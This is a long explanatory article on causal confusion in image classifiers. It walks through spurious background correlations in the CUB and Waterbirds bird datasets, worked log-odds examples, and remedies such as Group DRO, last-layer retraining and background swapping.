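# Causal confusion in image classifiers and whether explanation methods can reveal it

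## What causal confusion means for an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one class from a fixed list, for example one of 200 bird species. Causal confusion occurs when the classifier predicts the class from something that merely accompanies the object in its training photographs, such as the water behind a gull. Its predictions then fail when the water is missing or appears behind a different bird. Accuracy figures usually don't reveal the fault, because the test photographs tend to come from the same collection as the training photographs and show the same water. Researchers have therefore turned to explanation methods, which are procedures meant to show what in an image a prediction depended on.

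An image classifier is causally confused when its output depends on a feature that does not determine the correct label. For example, a classifier might correctly label a photograph of a western gull standing on a rock with open sea behind it. The sea does not determine the species, because the same bird in a car park is still a western gull. The classifier may still rely on the sea, and knowledge of birds cannot settle whether it does. To find out, someone has to replace the sea, keep the bird, and run the classifier again. If the label changes, the classifier was relying on the sea and is causally confused.

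The two questions are easy to confuse, especially when looking at a picture that highlights the water. The picture is evidence only about the model. The viewer already knew that water shouldn't affect the classification.

"Determine" also needs some care. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) distinguishes features that cause an object to be present in an image from features that the object's presence causes. Its example is a picture with a bridge and a car, where the question is why the car is there, and the bridge is a reasonable part of the answer. Similarly, the sea is part of the reason a gull is in the frame, while the gull's bill is, strictly speaking, an effect of its being a gull. Neither fact matters to the label. The question about the world is whether a feature helps make "western gull" the correct name for this bird, which the bill does and the sea does not.

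### How a classifier arrives at a label

The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A network takes the pixel values of the photograph and produces one raw score per class, called a logit. With 200 species there are 200 logits, and the species with the highest is the prediction. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit for western gull is 2 higher than the logit for California gull, western gull gets about 7.4 times the probability.

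Training sets the network's weights by running labelled photographs through it, measuring how far the predicted probabilities for each photograph fall from the correct label, and averaging this error over the training set. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average, and repeats the process many thousands of times. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) points out that this optimisation takes no account of whether an attribute of the image is spurious. The network can therefore learn to rely on the bill, the sea or both, depending on what lowers the average error.

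Afterwards the developers measure accuracy on held-out photographs, which the network did not see in training. They can also compute an attribution heat map to investigate how the network reaches its outputs. An attribution method scores each pixel or region by its contribution to a chosen output, such as the logit for western gull, and the heat map shows these scores as colours over the photograph. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, call this a reduced form of explanation. An ideal explanation would extract the whole causal chain from input to output, but they note that no method for doing this existed.

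### Where the term comes from

The term "causal confusion" entered machine learning through imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded demonstrations. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) mostly uses "causal misidentification" in the text for the same thing.

De Haan and colleagues illustrate causal confusion with two networks that learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. Model A receives an image of the windshield and dashboard. Model B has the same design and receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both predict the human's actions well on the recordings, but only model B drives well on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, and model A has learned to brake only when the light is on, treating an effect of braking as its cause. De Haan and colleagues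 consider worse performance with more information the telltale symptom of causal confusion.

The car is a thought experiment, but they ran equivalent experiments on simple control tasks and Atari games. In Pong, they printed the player's previous move as a small symbol on the screen. The network that saw the symbol predicted the expert's held-out moves better than one that did not, but scored worse when it played. They also reproduce results from a simulated driving study by Wang and colleagues, where a network given the car's recent path had lower prediction error on held-out recordings than one without it (0.834 against 0.989), but nearly twice the collisions (6.49 against 3.38).

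Much of this applies to a classifier that never acts. The bird network also learns from recorded pairs of input and answer, and a good score on held-out pairs doesn't rule out causal confusion. The same kind of test works for both. As de Haan and colleagues remark, one could switch the brake light on or off by hand, and the expert's braking would not change. This experiment tests whether the light causes the expert to brake. To test whether the model relies on the light, one switches the light and watches the network instead.

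*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) uses a lawn sprinkler to explain the difference between intervening on a variable and merely observing it. Days when the sprinkler happens to be running cluster in certain seasons, so whether the pavement is slippery on those days depends partly on how much it rains in those seasons. Turning the sprinkler on by hand makes its state independent of the season. An ordinary collection of gull photographs is like the days when the sprinkler happened to be running, because it shows gulls in whatever surroundings they were found.

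A bird classifier's output has no influence on the next photograph, whereas a driving network's output affects its later inputs. When the driving network brakes, the brake light comes on and appears in the next image, and the network's mistakes lead it into situations the expert never recorded. De Haan and colleagues say that accidental correlates do no harm as long as training and test data follow the same distribution, which is the usual assumption for classifiers. For a classifier, the harm therefore has to come from a change in the data, such as when somebody photographs a gull inland or uses the classifier in a new region. The causal structure also differs, because the brake light is an effect of the braking that the network predicts, while the sea and the species name both result from the bird's biology.

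Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute that the failure in de Haan and colleagues' experiments is causal. They argue that the learner in those experiments observes every relevant variable, so there is no hidden common cause. With unlimited data covering every situation, they say, plain copying would recover the expert's behaviour. They attribute the failure to limited data or a model too restricted to represent the expert, made worse by feedback. They call the result covariate shift, a change in the inputs between training and use, and accept the causal diagnosis only where an unobserved common cause exists.

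Spencer and colleagues do not apply their argument to birds, but it would imply that a large enough collection of photographs, with every species on every background, would prevent causal confusion. That is probably right but of little practical help, since photographs of wild birds lack full coverage. In one robotics case, even full coverage is not enough. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) study a module that receives a robot's planned action as an input and must predict the difference between a human operator's action and that planned action. Part of the answer is therefore a copy of the input with its sign flipped, and they prove that the module ends up learning the operator's whole action from scratch, however much data it gets. Bird photographs contain no such built-in mathematical identity, so the data-coverage account works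 better for classifiers than for this module. It is also compatible with the causal account. Gaps in coverage explain why the network could end up relying on the sea, and the two questions show what is wrong with that reliance.

The term is now used beyond imitation learning. *GABRIL* (2025), a paper on using human gaze data to guide imitation learners, describes reliance on irrelevant, non-causal factors as a common problem in training neural networks of any kind.

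### Neighbouring terms

Several older labels cover nearly the same ground, and many papers use them interchangeably.

A *spurious correlation* is a property of data. In statistics, the term means that two quantities vary together, by chance or because a third factor drives both, although neither causes the other. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey that uses landbirds and waterbirds as its running example, calls a correlation spurious if it links the label to a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task. Some of these correlations exist in the world, since waterbirds spend more time on water. Others come from how people gathered the data, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. The survey also rejects a narrower definition by Ye and colleagues, which requires that the spurious attribute not predict the class. The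 wider definition suits birds better. If all thirty training photographs of a species show the sea, the correlation between sea and species is perfect, but it is still spurious because the sea is not part of the bird.

A spurious correlation can exist in the training data without any model using it. The survey calls it a *shortcut* when a model does use it. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, instead define shortcuts by test results, as decision rules that do well on data like the training data and fail on data that differ systematically. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed, because it had learned location and ignored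 shape. Their definition is somewhat broader than causal confusion. It also covers a network that labels a cat with elephant-skin texture as an elephant, even though an animal's skin, unlike the sea, is part of the animal.

*Clever Hans* behaviour is named after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioner's face. Lapuschkin and colleagues found a close parallel in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of labelled photographs. About a fifth of its horse pictures had a source tag in a corner, and one classifier relied on the tag. Removing the tag weakened the prediction "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* would class this behaviour as a shortcut under another name. The survey recommends reserving *confounder* for its causal meaning, a common cause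 of two things. In the gull photograph, the confounder would be the bird's traits, which lead it to live by the sea and also to be called a gull.

The term "causal confusion" adds an explicit causal claim to this vocabulary. Such claims are rare in research on spurious correlations. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 papers on the subject and found that only 12 (4%) defined spuriousness causally. The most common criterion, used in 126 papers, was whether a correlation holds up on new data. Other criteria were whether it was relevant to the task, whether a human would use it, and whether it did harm.

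### Can a classifier be confused?

A reasonable objection to the idea of causal confusion is that a classifier has no beliefs about causes, so it can't have wrong ones. It just learned a rule that fits the photographs and labels it was given. Geirhos and colleagues themselves say that a network cannot possibly infer from the stars and moons that shape was the intended rule and location was not. If the objection is right, "confusion" is at best a metaphor for people's disappointment with the rule the classifier learned.

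The objection is stronger when the context is good evidence, as it often is. Cornell Lab's *Building Skills the 4 Keys to Bird Identification* describes each species by its size and shape, colour pattern, behaviour and habitat. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) gives cases where the background is critical, such as using the owners beside a dog to tell whose dog it is. A correlation can also be dependable without being causal. Bell and Wang give the example of the tides, which rise and fall with the brightness of the night because both depend on the moon. Changing the tide would not change the light, but someone could still predict the tide fairly well from the light.

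Current models rely mainly on the object but also use context. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports that removing the natural background while keeping the object lowers accuracy by roughly 12 to 16 percentage points, and that six models shown only the background still named the correct class 13.3% of the time on average.

Causal confusion is a mismatch between what the network relies on and what people want to use it for, so the fault doesn't lie in the network alone. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* illustrates this by reversing the task. If the aim were to sort pictures by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one. When the classifier is supposed to name the bird wherever it appears, a sea background is spurious, however well it predicts the label in the training set.

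This leaves room for legitimate use of context, but how much is hard to say. *Spawrious* (2023) sets the limit at the point where the background alone is enough to trigger a class with no such object in the picture. By that criterion, the 13.3% is already a warning. But the criterion misses the gull in the car park, where a bird is present and the network still gets it wrong. Birders' practice suggests a better criterion, which is that a classifier is causally confused if it follows the background when bird and background disagree. Birders use habitat to decide what to expect, but they let the plumage overrule it. The Cornell guide lists the killdeer, a shorebird, as often far from water, in car parks and on lawns, and birders who see the two dark bands across its breast still identify it as a killdeer there.

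If spuriousness depends on intended use, no explanation method can establish it from the network and the image alone. A heat map could at most provide evidence that the classifier relies on the sea. Someone who knows the classifier's purpose has to judge whether that reliance is spurious.

### The bird photographs

Most of the relevant experiments use one dataset, CUB-200-2011. Wah, Branson and colleagues (*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, 2011) collected 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species from Flickr and paid online workers to check them. Most species have 60 photographs. The usual split, also used in *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2023), puts 5,994 photographs in the training set, about 30 per species, and 5,794 in the test set.

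The annotations are unusually rich:

- a bounding box around the bird
- the positions of 15 body parts, each the median of five workers' clicks
- 312 yes-or-no visual attributes in 28 groups (belly colour alone has 15 options)
- a segmentation, which marks every pixel as bird or background

Three properties make causal confusion likely here. First, the differences between species can be tiny. Wah and colleagues describe some pairs, many of them sparrows, as nearly indistinguishable even for expert bird watchers. Second, there are few photographs per species, so a handful of pictures from one lake can make up a good part of the training images for a bird. Third, the backgrounds vary with habitat. Aniraj and colleagues name the same conditions when they explain why fine-grained classification, the sorting of closely related categories, is especially prone to background bias. For example, if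 two species differ only by a faint stripe, and one usually sits in reeds and the other on fences, a network trained on thirty photographs of each may learn to rely on the reeds, which cover far more pixels than the stripe.

The annotations also make the fault testable. Most of the 312 attributes describe the colour, pattern or shape of a particular body part, so they give a rough list of the features a classifier should use. The segmentations let researchers cut out a bird and place it against another background, which is how the Waterbirds dataset was made, and check whether the bright areas of a heat map fall on the bird. However, no annotation records the background, so researchers have to discover any spurious link between background and species in the original photographs.

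In the first results, from 2011, the program identified the correct species in only 10.3% of uncropped photographs, and in 17.3% when it was given the true positions of the body parts. The networks of Aniraj and colleagues reach about 90% on the same test photographs. That score may be somewhat inflated. Caltech, which hosts the dataset, warns that its images overlap with ImageNet, the large photo collection on which developers commonly train a network before they adapt it to birds, so a network may already have been trained on some of the test photographs. The more serious limitation is that the test photographs show the birds in the same habitats as the training photographs, so a network can score well whether it relies on the stripe or the reeds.

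## How training on correlated data makes a classifier rely on the background

A network can learn to rely on the background even when training works as intended. If the background of a bird photo predicts the label more reliably than the visible parts of the bird do, relying on the background gives a lower average error than relying on the bird.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has to sort photographs into waterbirds and landbirds, with equal numbers of each in the training set. The background matches the label in 95% of the photographs, with water behind a waterbird or land behind a landbird. The bird's visible traits match the label in 90%. In the other 10%, the bird is far away, half hidden or oddly lit, and looks more like the other class. Suppose also that the two clues are independent given the label, so misleading backgrounds are equally common whether or not the bird's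 visible traits match the label.

The best classifier weighs each clue by its log-odds, the natural logarithm of how many times more often the clue is right than wrong. This is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the background and ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 for the bird. Because the clues are independent, their log-odds add. When a bird that looks like a waterbird appears against water, the total in favour of "waterbird" is 5.14, a probability of 99.4%. When a bird that looks like a landbird appears against water, the total still favours "waterbird" by about 0.75, a probability of 68%. The best classifier therefore follows the background whenever the two clues conflict, so it gives the same labels as a classifier that ignores the bird.

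| Which clues are right | Share of training photographs | Following the background | Following the bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 85.5% | right | right |
| Background only | 9.5% | right | wrong |
| Bird only | 4.5% | wrong | right |
| Neither | 0.5% | wrong | wrong |
| **Accuracy in training** | | **95%** | **90%** |
| **Accuracy where the background disagrees with the label** | | **0%** | **90%** |

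The bird-only classifier is 90% accurate on any background, but it makes twice as many errors as the classifier that relies on the background, both on the training set and on held-out photographs from the same collection. A developer who compares the two on those photographs will therefore pick the one that fails on a gull in a car park. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a more general version of this result for regression models. It shows a trade-off between test error and how strongly the output varies with the spurious feature, so relying on that feature can improve performance as long as the test data resemble the training data.

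This outcome depends on the bird's visible traits being a less reliable clue than the background. If those traits matched the label in 98% of photographs, their log-odds would be 3.89, and the classifier would follow the bird whenever the two clues conflicted.

### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset with this structure from the CUB photographs. They labelled seabirds (such as gulls, puffins and terns) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. They used the CUB segmentations to cut out each bird and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a large collection of pictures of locations. The water scenes show oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of each class has the matching background,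 so the four groups (each class on each background) have very different sizes.

| Group | Training photographs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |

In the test set, half of each class is on water and half on land, so there are enough of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in whichever of the four groups the model does worst. Sagawa and colleagues calculate average accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of that set, so a model that got every one of them wrong would lose only 1.2 percentage points of average accuracy.

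They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet. After long training, it labelled every training photograph correctly. On the test set, its average accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. When they stopped after a single pass through the data, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was only 6.7%, close to the 0% in the worked example.

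The unequal class sizes make waterbirds on land even harder to classify correctly. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.3 to 1, which adds 1.20 to the log-odds of "landbird" before the classifier uses any evidence from the picture. With the clue strengths of the worked example, a clearly visible waterbird in a forest then has 2.20 in its favour and 4.14 against. A landbird on a lake has 3.40 in its favour and 2.94 against, so the classifier would get it right.

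The fully trained network's 60% is well above zero, probably because some photographs show the bird clearly enough to outweigh the background. A sharp picture of a pelican can outweigh the bamboo behind it in a way that a blurred picture of a tern can't. Adding log-odds seems to describe real networks fairly well. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that a network's logits for a Waterbirds picture are close to the sum of its logits for the bird alone and for the background alone.

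Recent results for ordinary training are somewhat better, but the gap remains. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) reports 74.9% accuracy on the worst group and 93.6% over the whole test set. The paper also tests large pretrained models that were not trained on the skewed Waterbirds training set, so any reliance on the background came from their own training data. CLIP, which was trained to match web images with captions, reached only 31.5% on the worst group. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model from 2025, reached 70.6% with a prompt telling it to ignore the background, and did much worse without that prompt.

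One remedy is Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues designed to minimise the error of the worst group instead of the average error. When the network could fit every training photograph, Group DRO made no difference to average accuracy and left worst-group accuracy at 76.9%. Combined with a strong penalty on large weights, or with early stopping, it raised worst-group accuracy to about 85%. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists 91.6% for Group DRO, but Roder and Schweighofer got only 82.2%. They chose when to stop training by overall accuracy, without using the group labels, which probably explains much of the difference. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested such remedies with validation data as skewed as the training data, and found that having so few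 exceptions to the correlation made choosing between models unreliable. Waterbirds has a balanced validation set, which makes this choice easier than it is with most real collections.

### Features that are easy to learn

The worked example assumes a learner that finds the best classifier. A real network learns in small steps and tends to pick up easy features first, a tendency called simplicity bias. Delzer and Bender describe it as a preference for easily fitted cues, such as background textures, colour casts and watermarks, over more complex but relevant ones. A forest is easy to tell from a lake by colour and texture, but the shape of a bill is harder to learn because it changes with the bird's pose.

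Kirichenko and colleagues isolated the effect with pictures made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed one of two things that were harder to tell apart, such as a photograph of a car or a truck. The bottom half always matched the label. When the top half also matched it in every training picture, the network scored 0% on test pictures where the halves disagreed. Both halves predicted the label perfectly in training, so log-odds can't explain this result. The difference must come from how easy each half was to learn. When the digit matched the label in 99% or 95% of training pictures, the networks learned the harder half well.

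Part of the reason is how training adjusts the weights. With cross-entropy, the standard loss, the training signal each photograph sends back through the logits is proportional to the gap between the predicted probability and the correct answer. At the start, when both classes have a probability of 0.5, the gap is 0.5 for every photograph. Once the network has learned the background and gives the matching class a probability of 0.95, the gap on a typical photograph is 0.05, so the signal for learning anything else, including the bird, is a tenth as strong.

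The exceptions still strongly affect training, with a gap of 0.95 each. If a network follows the background with well-calibrated probabilities, the 240 exceptions in Waterbirds contribute as much of the remaining training signal as the other 4,555 photographs combined. The network can fit these exceptions by learning what the birds look like or by memorising the 240 photographs.

### What overparameterisation adds

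An overparameterised model is larger than it needs to be to fit every training example, so it can memorise exceptions. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, studied how overparameterisation affects the worst group. Ordinary training did badly on that group at every model size, so they weighted the training photographs to give all four groups equal influence, and then increased the model's size.

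The Waterbirds experiment used a simple classifier on top of a fixed, pretrained network and varied the number of features the classifier could use. With 90 features, the classifier couldn't fit all the training photographs and had a worst-group error of 26.6%. Models large enough to fit them all had a worst-group error of at least 42.4%, although their average error was lower. When a full network was trained to recognise hair colour in photographs of faces, its worst-group error also rose with size, from 25.6% to over 60%.

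Their explanation is that training favours models that memorise as few examples as possible. In the worked example, a model that follows the background can fit the training set perfectly by memorising the 5% of photographs where the background is misleading, or about 240 out of 4,795. A model that follows the bird would have to memorise twice as many, about 480, because the bird is misleading in 10% of them. A small model can't memorise either set, so when the exceptions are weighted heavily in training, it does best by learning a rule that works for them too.

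They prove this for a linear model in which each input has a core feature, a spurious feature and many noise features that the model can use to memorise examples. Training the model to fit all the data leads to the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. If the solution uses only the spurious feature, that sum is at most *γ*₁² + *γ*₂*n*ₘᵢₙ/*σ*², where *n*ₘᵢₙ is the number of exceptions, *σ*² is the strength of the noise features, and *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ are constants. If it uses only the core feature, the sum is at least *γ*₃*n*/*σ*², where *n* is the size of the training set and *γ*₃ is another constant. When there are few exceptions and the core feature is noisy, the spurious solution has the smaller sum. The theorem covers only data with at most one exception in about 2,000 examples. But in simulations with one exception in ten, large models still did far worse on the worst group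 than small ones, and replacing the spurious feature with noise removed the harm.

The explanation also suggests discarding data as a remedy. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group down to the size of the smallest. For Waterbirds this leaves 56 photographs per group, which together make up less than 5% of the training set. Memorising the exceptions then has no advantage, and larger models do better on the worst group. Kirichenko and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% for a network trained this way. Giving the exceptions more weight doesn't have this effect in a model that can fit all the training data, because in the linear analysis such a model reaches the same solution whatever the weights.

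The choice of examples within a group, such as which waterbirds appear against a forest, seems to matter as well as their number. *Mind the Tail* (2026), a paper on choosing small training subsets, found that with identical group quotas, a subset of easy examples gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.0%, while a subset of difficult ones gave 52.2%.

### Would more data help?

Robert Kirk and David Krueger, two machine-learning researchers, argue that more data of the same kind won't solve the problem if a hidden variable differs between the places where people collect the data and the places where they use the model. Their example is predicting whether someone buys ice cream from whether they are wearing shorts. Shorts predict ice cream purchases well on sunny days and badly on others, but the model's inputs don't include the weather.

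The same argument works for habitat and species. Suppose some of the photographers were on the coast and the others inland, and the model can't observe which. Let *c* be the coastal share of the photographs that show water behind the bird. The probability that a bird in front of water is a western gull is then

*P*(gull | water) = *c* · *P*(gull | water, coast) + (1 − *c*) · *P*(gull | water, inland).

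Instead of *c*, Kirk and Krueger use the share across all cases, which here would be the coastal share of all photographs, with or without water. Counting only photographs with water is correct when coastal photographs show water more often than inland ones, but the argument holds with either share.

In their invented example, 90% of birds in front of water on the coast are western gulls, compared with 25% inland. If 80% of the training photographs with water come from the coast, the model learns a probability of 0.90 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 77%. Ten times as many photographs from the same places would only make this estimate more precise. In a region where 20% of such photographs come from the coast, the correct figure is 38%, so water should count against "western gull". Adding photographs from the new region doesn't fix this either, because an even mixture of the two collections gives 57.5%,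 which is wrong in both places.

Kirk and Krueger note that the argument applies only when the input leaves the answer partly open. If the photograph shows the bird clearly enough to settle the species, the probability of each species given both bird and background is the same on the coast and inland, and a network that had learned to recognise the bird would not need the water. The argument is therefore strongest for distant birds, poor light and species that look nearly alike. But even when the photograph is clear, the network may not have learned to use the bird. The networks trained on Waterbirds fitted every training photograph and still failed on the worst group.

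*OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence* (OOD means "out of distribution"), a comment on the argument, objects that a deep network can infer hidden variables for itself. For example, it might infer the coast from surf and kelp. The reply is that a network trained on fixed data can form such hypotheses but can't determine which are correct without labels for the environment or data from interventions. The comment cites Gregor Mendel, who discovered hereditary factors he couldn't observe, and the reply points out that he needed experiments to do it.

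For photographs the objection is partly right. A network can learn to infer the hidden variable, whether the photograph was taken on the coast, from visible surf. It can do this without coast labels because using the surf lowers the training error. Its predictions would then stay more accurate when the mix of coastal and inland photographs changes. But the causal confusion would remain, because the network would still predict the species from the scene and would still misclassify the gull in the car park.

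Another reply is that a big enough model would drop shallow patterns if its training data were so large and varied that they fit poorly, but the evidence is mixed. In tests by Roder and Schweighofer, CLIP did very badly on Waterbirds but beat most of the specially trained networks on Spawrious, which shows dogs against unusual backgrounds. They suggest this is because dog pictures are common in CLIP's training data and are not strongly tied to particular backgrounds. Scale seems to help when the larger dataset happens to break the correlation.

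Training on a different kind of data does help. When Kirichenko and colleagues built a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the label only half the time, ordinary training reached 91.9% accuracy on the worst group. Photographs of every species on every background would prevent causal confusion, as noted earlier, but only if the combinations are common enough that the background no longer predicts the label. The standard Waterbirds training set already contains every combination, but not in those proportions.

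### Retraining only the last layer

A network can fail on the worst group even though it has learned to recognise the birds, because the background overrides what it has learned. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by replacing the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained on the usual 95% correlation had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the normal test pictures and 93.7% on the grey ones. For a network trained on a 100% correlation, the figures were 38.4% and 94.0%. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%, slightly more than the other two on the grey pictures.

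A network's earlier layers turn the photograph into a list of numbers, or features, and the last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of them. If some features respond to the bird and others to the water, the last layer can give too much weight to the water features. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore kept the earlier layers and replaced the last one with a new layer fitted on held-out photographs, with equal numbers from all four groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, as the worked example would lead us to expect, since a classifier that stops using the background loses a clue that usually helps.

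Some of the bird features may predate the training on Waterbirds, because the networks started from ImageNet weights and ImageNet contains many birds. Kirichenko and colleagues did find similar results on the two-part pictures with networks that had not been pretrained. In the hardest case, however, where the digit matched the label in every training picture and the object below it was a car or truck, a new last layer could not recover the harder feature with high accuracy. Networks can therefore fail to learn the relevant feature, but only when the correlation is perfect and the relevant feature is much harder to learn than the spurious one.

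Last-layer retraining does not answer Kirk and Krueger, because choosing the right weights still requires photographs that break the correlation, even though the network has already learned the features it needs. Roder and Schweighofer repeated the comparison with the 240 exceptions removed from the training data.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy with exceptions | Without exceptions |
|---|---|---|
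| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Swapping backgrounds during training | over 92% | 92.2% |

When the training data contained no exceptions to the correlation, last-layer retraining did worse than no correction. The bottom row shows the paper's own method, which automatically cuts out the birds and pastes them onto other backgrounds to create the missing combinations. This is an intervention on the training data, one of the two things a network would need according to the reply to the comment.

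Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, reached the same conclusion by varying the balance directly. They found clear gains from retraining the last layer only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. At a given balance, retraining the last layer and training the whole network gave similar worst-group accuracy. Earlier work had reported gains even when the held-out photographs were as skewed as the training set, which suggested that retraining the last layer was useful in itself.

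To balance the groups, someone must first suspect that the background matters and sort the photographs by it. A variant called automatic feature reweighting avoids this by giving more weight to held-out photographs on which the first network did poorly. In Roder and Schweighofer's tests, it raised worst-group accuracy only from 74.9% to 78.6%.

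## How reliance on the background produces the wrong species

A classifier predicts the species with the highest logit, so a background causes an error when it raises the wrong species' logit above the right one's. For example, a bird of species A might sit in the kind of place where photographers usually find species B.

| | Species A | Species B |
|---|---|---|
| From the bird | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| From the background | 0.3 | 1.6 |
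| **Logit** | **4.3** | **4.8** |

The bird contributes 0.8 more to A's logit than to B's, but the background contributes 1.3 more to B's, so B has the higher logit, 4.8 to 4.3. If A and B were the only species, the softmax would give B a probability of 62%. Replacing the background with a car park that adds 0.4 to each logit changes the logits to 4.4 for A and 3.6 for B, so the classifier correctly predicts A with a probability of 69%.

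The classifier's reliance on the background is the change in a logit under such a swap. The swap lowers B's logit by 1.2 and raises A's by 0.1. Predictions depend only on differences between logits, so it is convenient to combine the two changes into a change in the margin, which is the logit of the correct species minus the highest logit of any other species. The margin goes from −0.5 to 0.8, a change of 1.3. *Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC* (2026) uses the same measure on gemstones. It edits photographs of 21 clear stones by painting dark deposits into the interior, leaves the outline, lighting and background unchanged, and records how far the margin for "clear" falls.

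Swapping the background can reveal reliance even when the predicted label stays the same. If the bird had contributed 5.0 to A's score instead of 4.0, the classifier would have been right on both backgrounds, with the same reliance of 1.3. Accuracy on swapped pictures therefore understates reliance, because it reflects only the swaps that change the predicted species. The result also depends on the new background, so it is better to try several backgrounds.

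The example assumes that the contributions of bird and background add up, which Kirichenko and colleagues found to be nearly true on Waterbirds. Zaazou and Thomas (2026) tested a similar idea in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, using 300,000 pictures of objects pasted onto scenes. They compared each picture's embedding, the list of numbers an image network computes from it, with the sum of the embeddings for the object alone and the scene alone. On a scale where 1 means that the two point in the same direction, SigLIP 2 and CLIP, which are trained on captioned images, scored 0.91 and 0.82, while DINOv2, which learns from images alone, scored 0.66. Addition is a good approximation for some networks and a rough one for others. The definition of reliance doesn't depend on this assumption, since a swap compares the logits for whole pictures.

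### From CUB to Waterbirds

Aniraj and colleagues measured how often changing the background makes a classifier name the wrong species. They trained classifiers on ordinary CUB photographs to name all 200 species, then tested them on CUB and on Waterbirds, which shows the same species pasted onto other scenes. They used two kinds of pretrained network, in three sizes. ConvNeXt, pretrained on ImageNet, is a convolutional network, which builds its features from small neighbouring areas of the image. ViT, taken from DINOv2, is a vision transformer, in which every patch of the image exchanges information with every other. In the main comparison, they froze the pretrained network and trained only a final layer. They also tested each classifier with the backgrounds blanked out, using a second network to find the bird's outline.

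| Network | CUB | Waterbirds | CUB, blanked | Waterbirds, blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-S | 86.56% | 55.82% | 78.60% | 67.12% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88.00% | 65.96% | 77.52% | 68.51% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 88.05% | 66.83% | 78.68% | 70.69% |
| ViT-S | 88.26% | 71.15% | 82.27% | 77.59% |
| ViT-B | 89.20% | 76.65% | 87.69% | 83.00% |
| ViT-L | 89.79% | 80.76% | 88.91% | 85.61% |

With the new backgrounds, ConvNeXt-B's accuracy fell by 22 percentage points and ViT-L's by 9. Every network did better on Waterbirds when the backgrounds were blanked out, even though none had trained on such images.

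Aniraj and colleagues also trained classifiers on photographs with the background blanked out. On Waterbirds pictures blanked the same way, ConvNeXt-B reached 80.10% and ViT-L reached 88.30%. Another variant ran the full picture through the network and then deleted the features at background positions. This raised the frozen ConvNeXt-B to 77.95% on Waterbirds but did not help the frozen ViT-B, probably because the transformer had already mixed background information into the features at the bird's position.

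Fine-tuning, which adjusts all the layers, raised ConvNeXt-B's accuracy on Waterbirds from 65.96% to 76.20% but lowered ViT-B's from 76.65% to 68.36%. Aniraj and colleagues suggest that longer training made the transformer overfit to the backgrounds in CUB. The experiment doesn't show that transformers in general react this way, because the two networks also differed in pretraining and input resolution. The result also depended on which of the transformer's features the final layer used. When that layer used only the average over all image patches, fine-tuning raised accuracy on Waterbirds from 24.71% to 67.74%.

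### How much of the drop is due to the scene?

A Waterbirds picture differs from the original photograph in more than its background. The cut-out bird may have hard edges, a missing tail tip or a rim of the old background, and the light on it may not match the new background.

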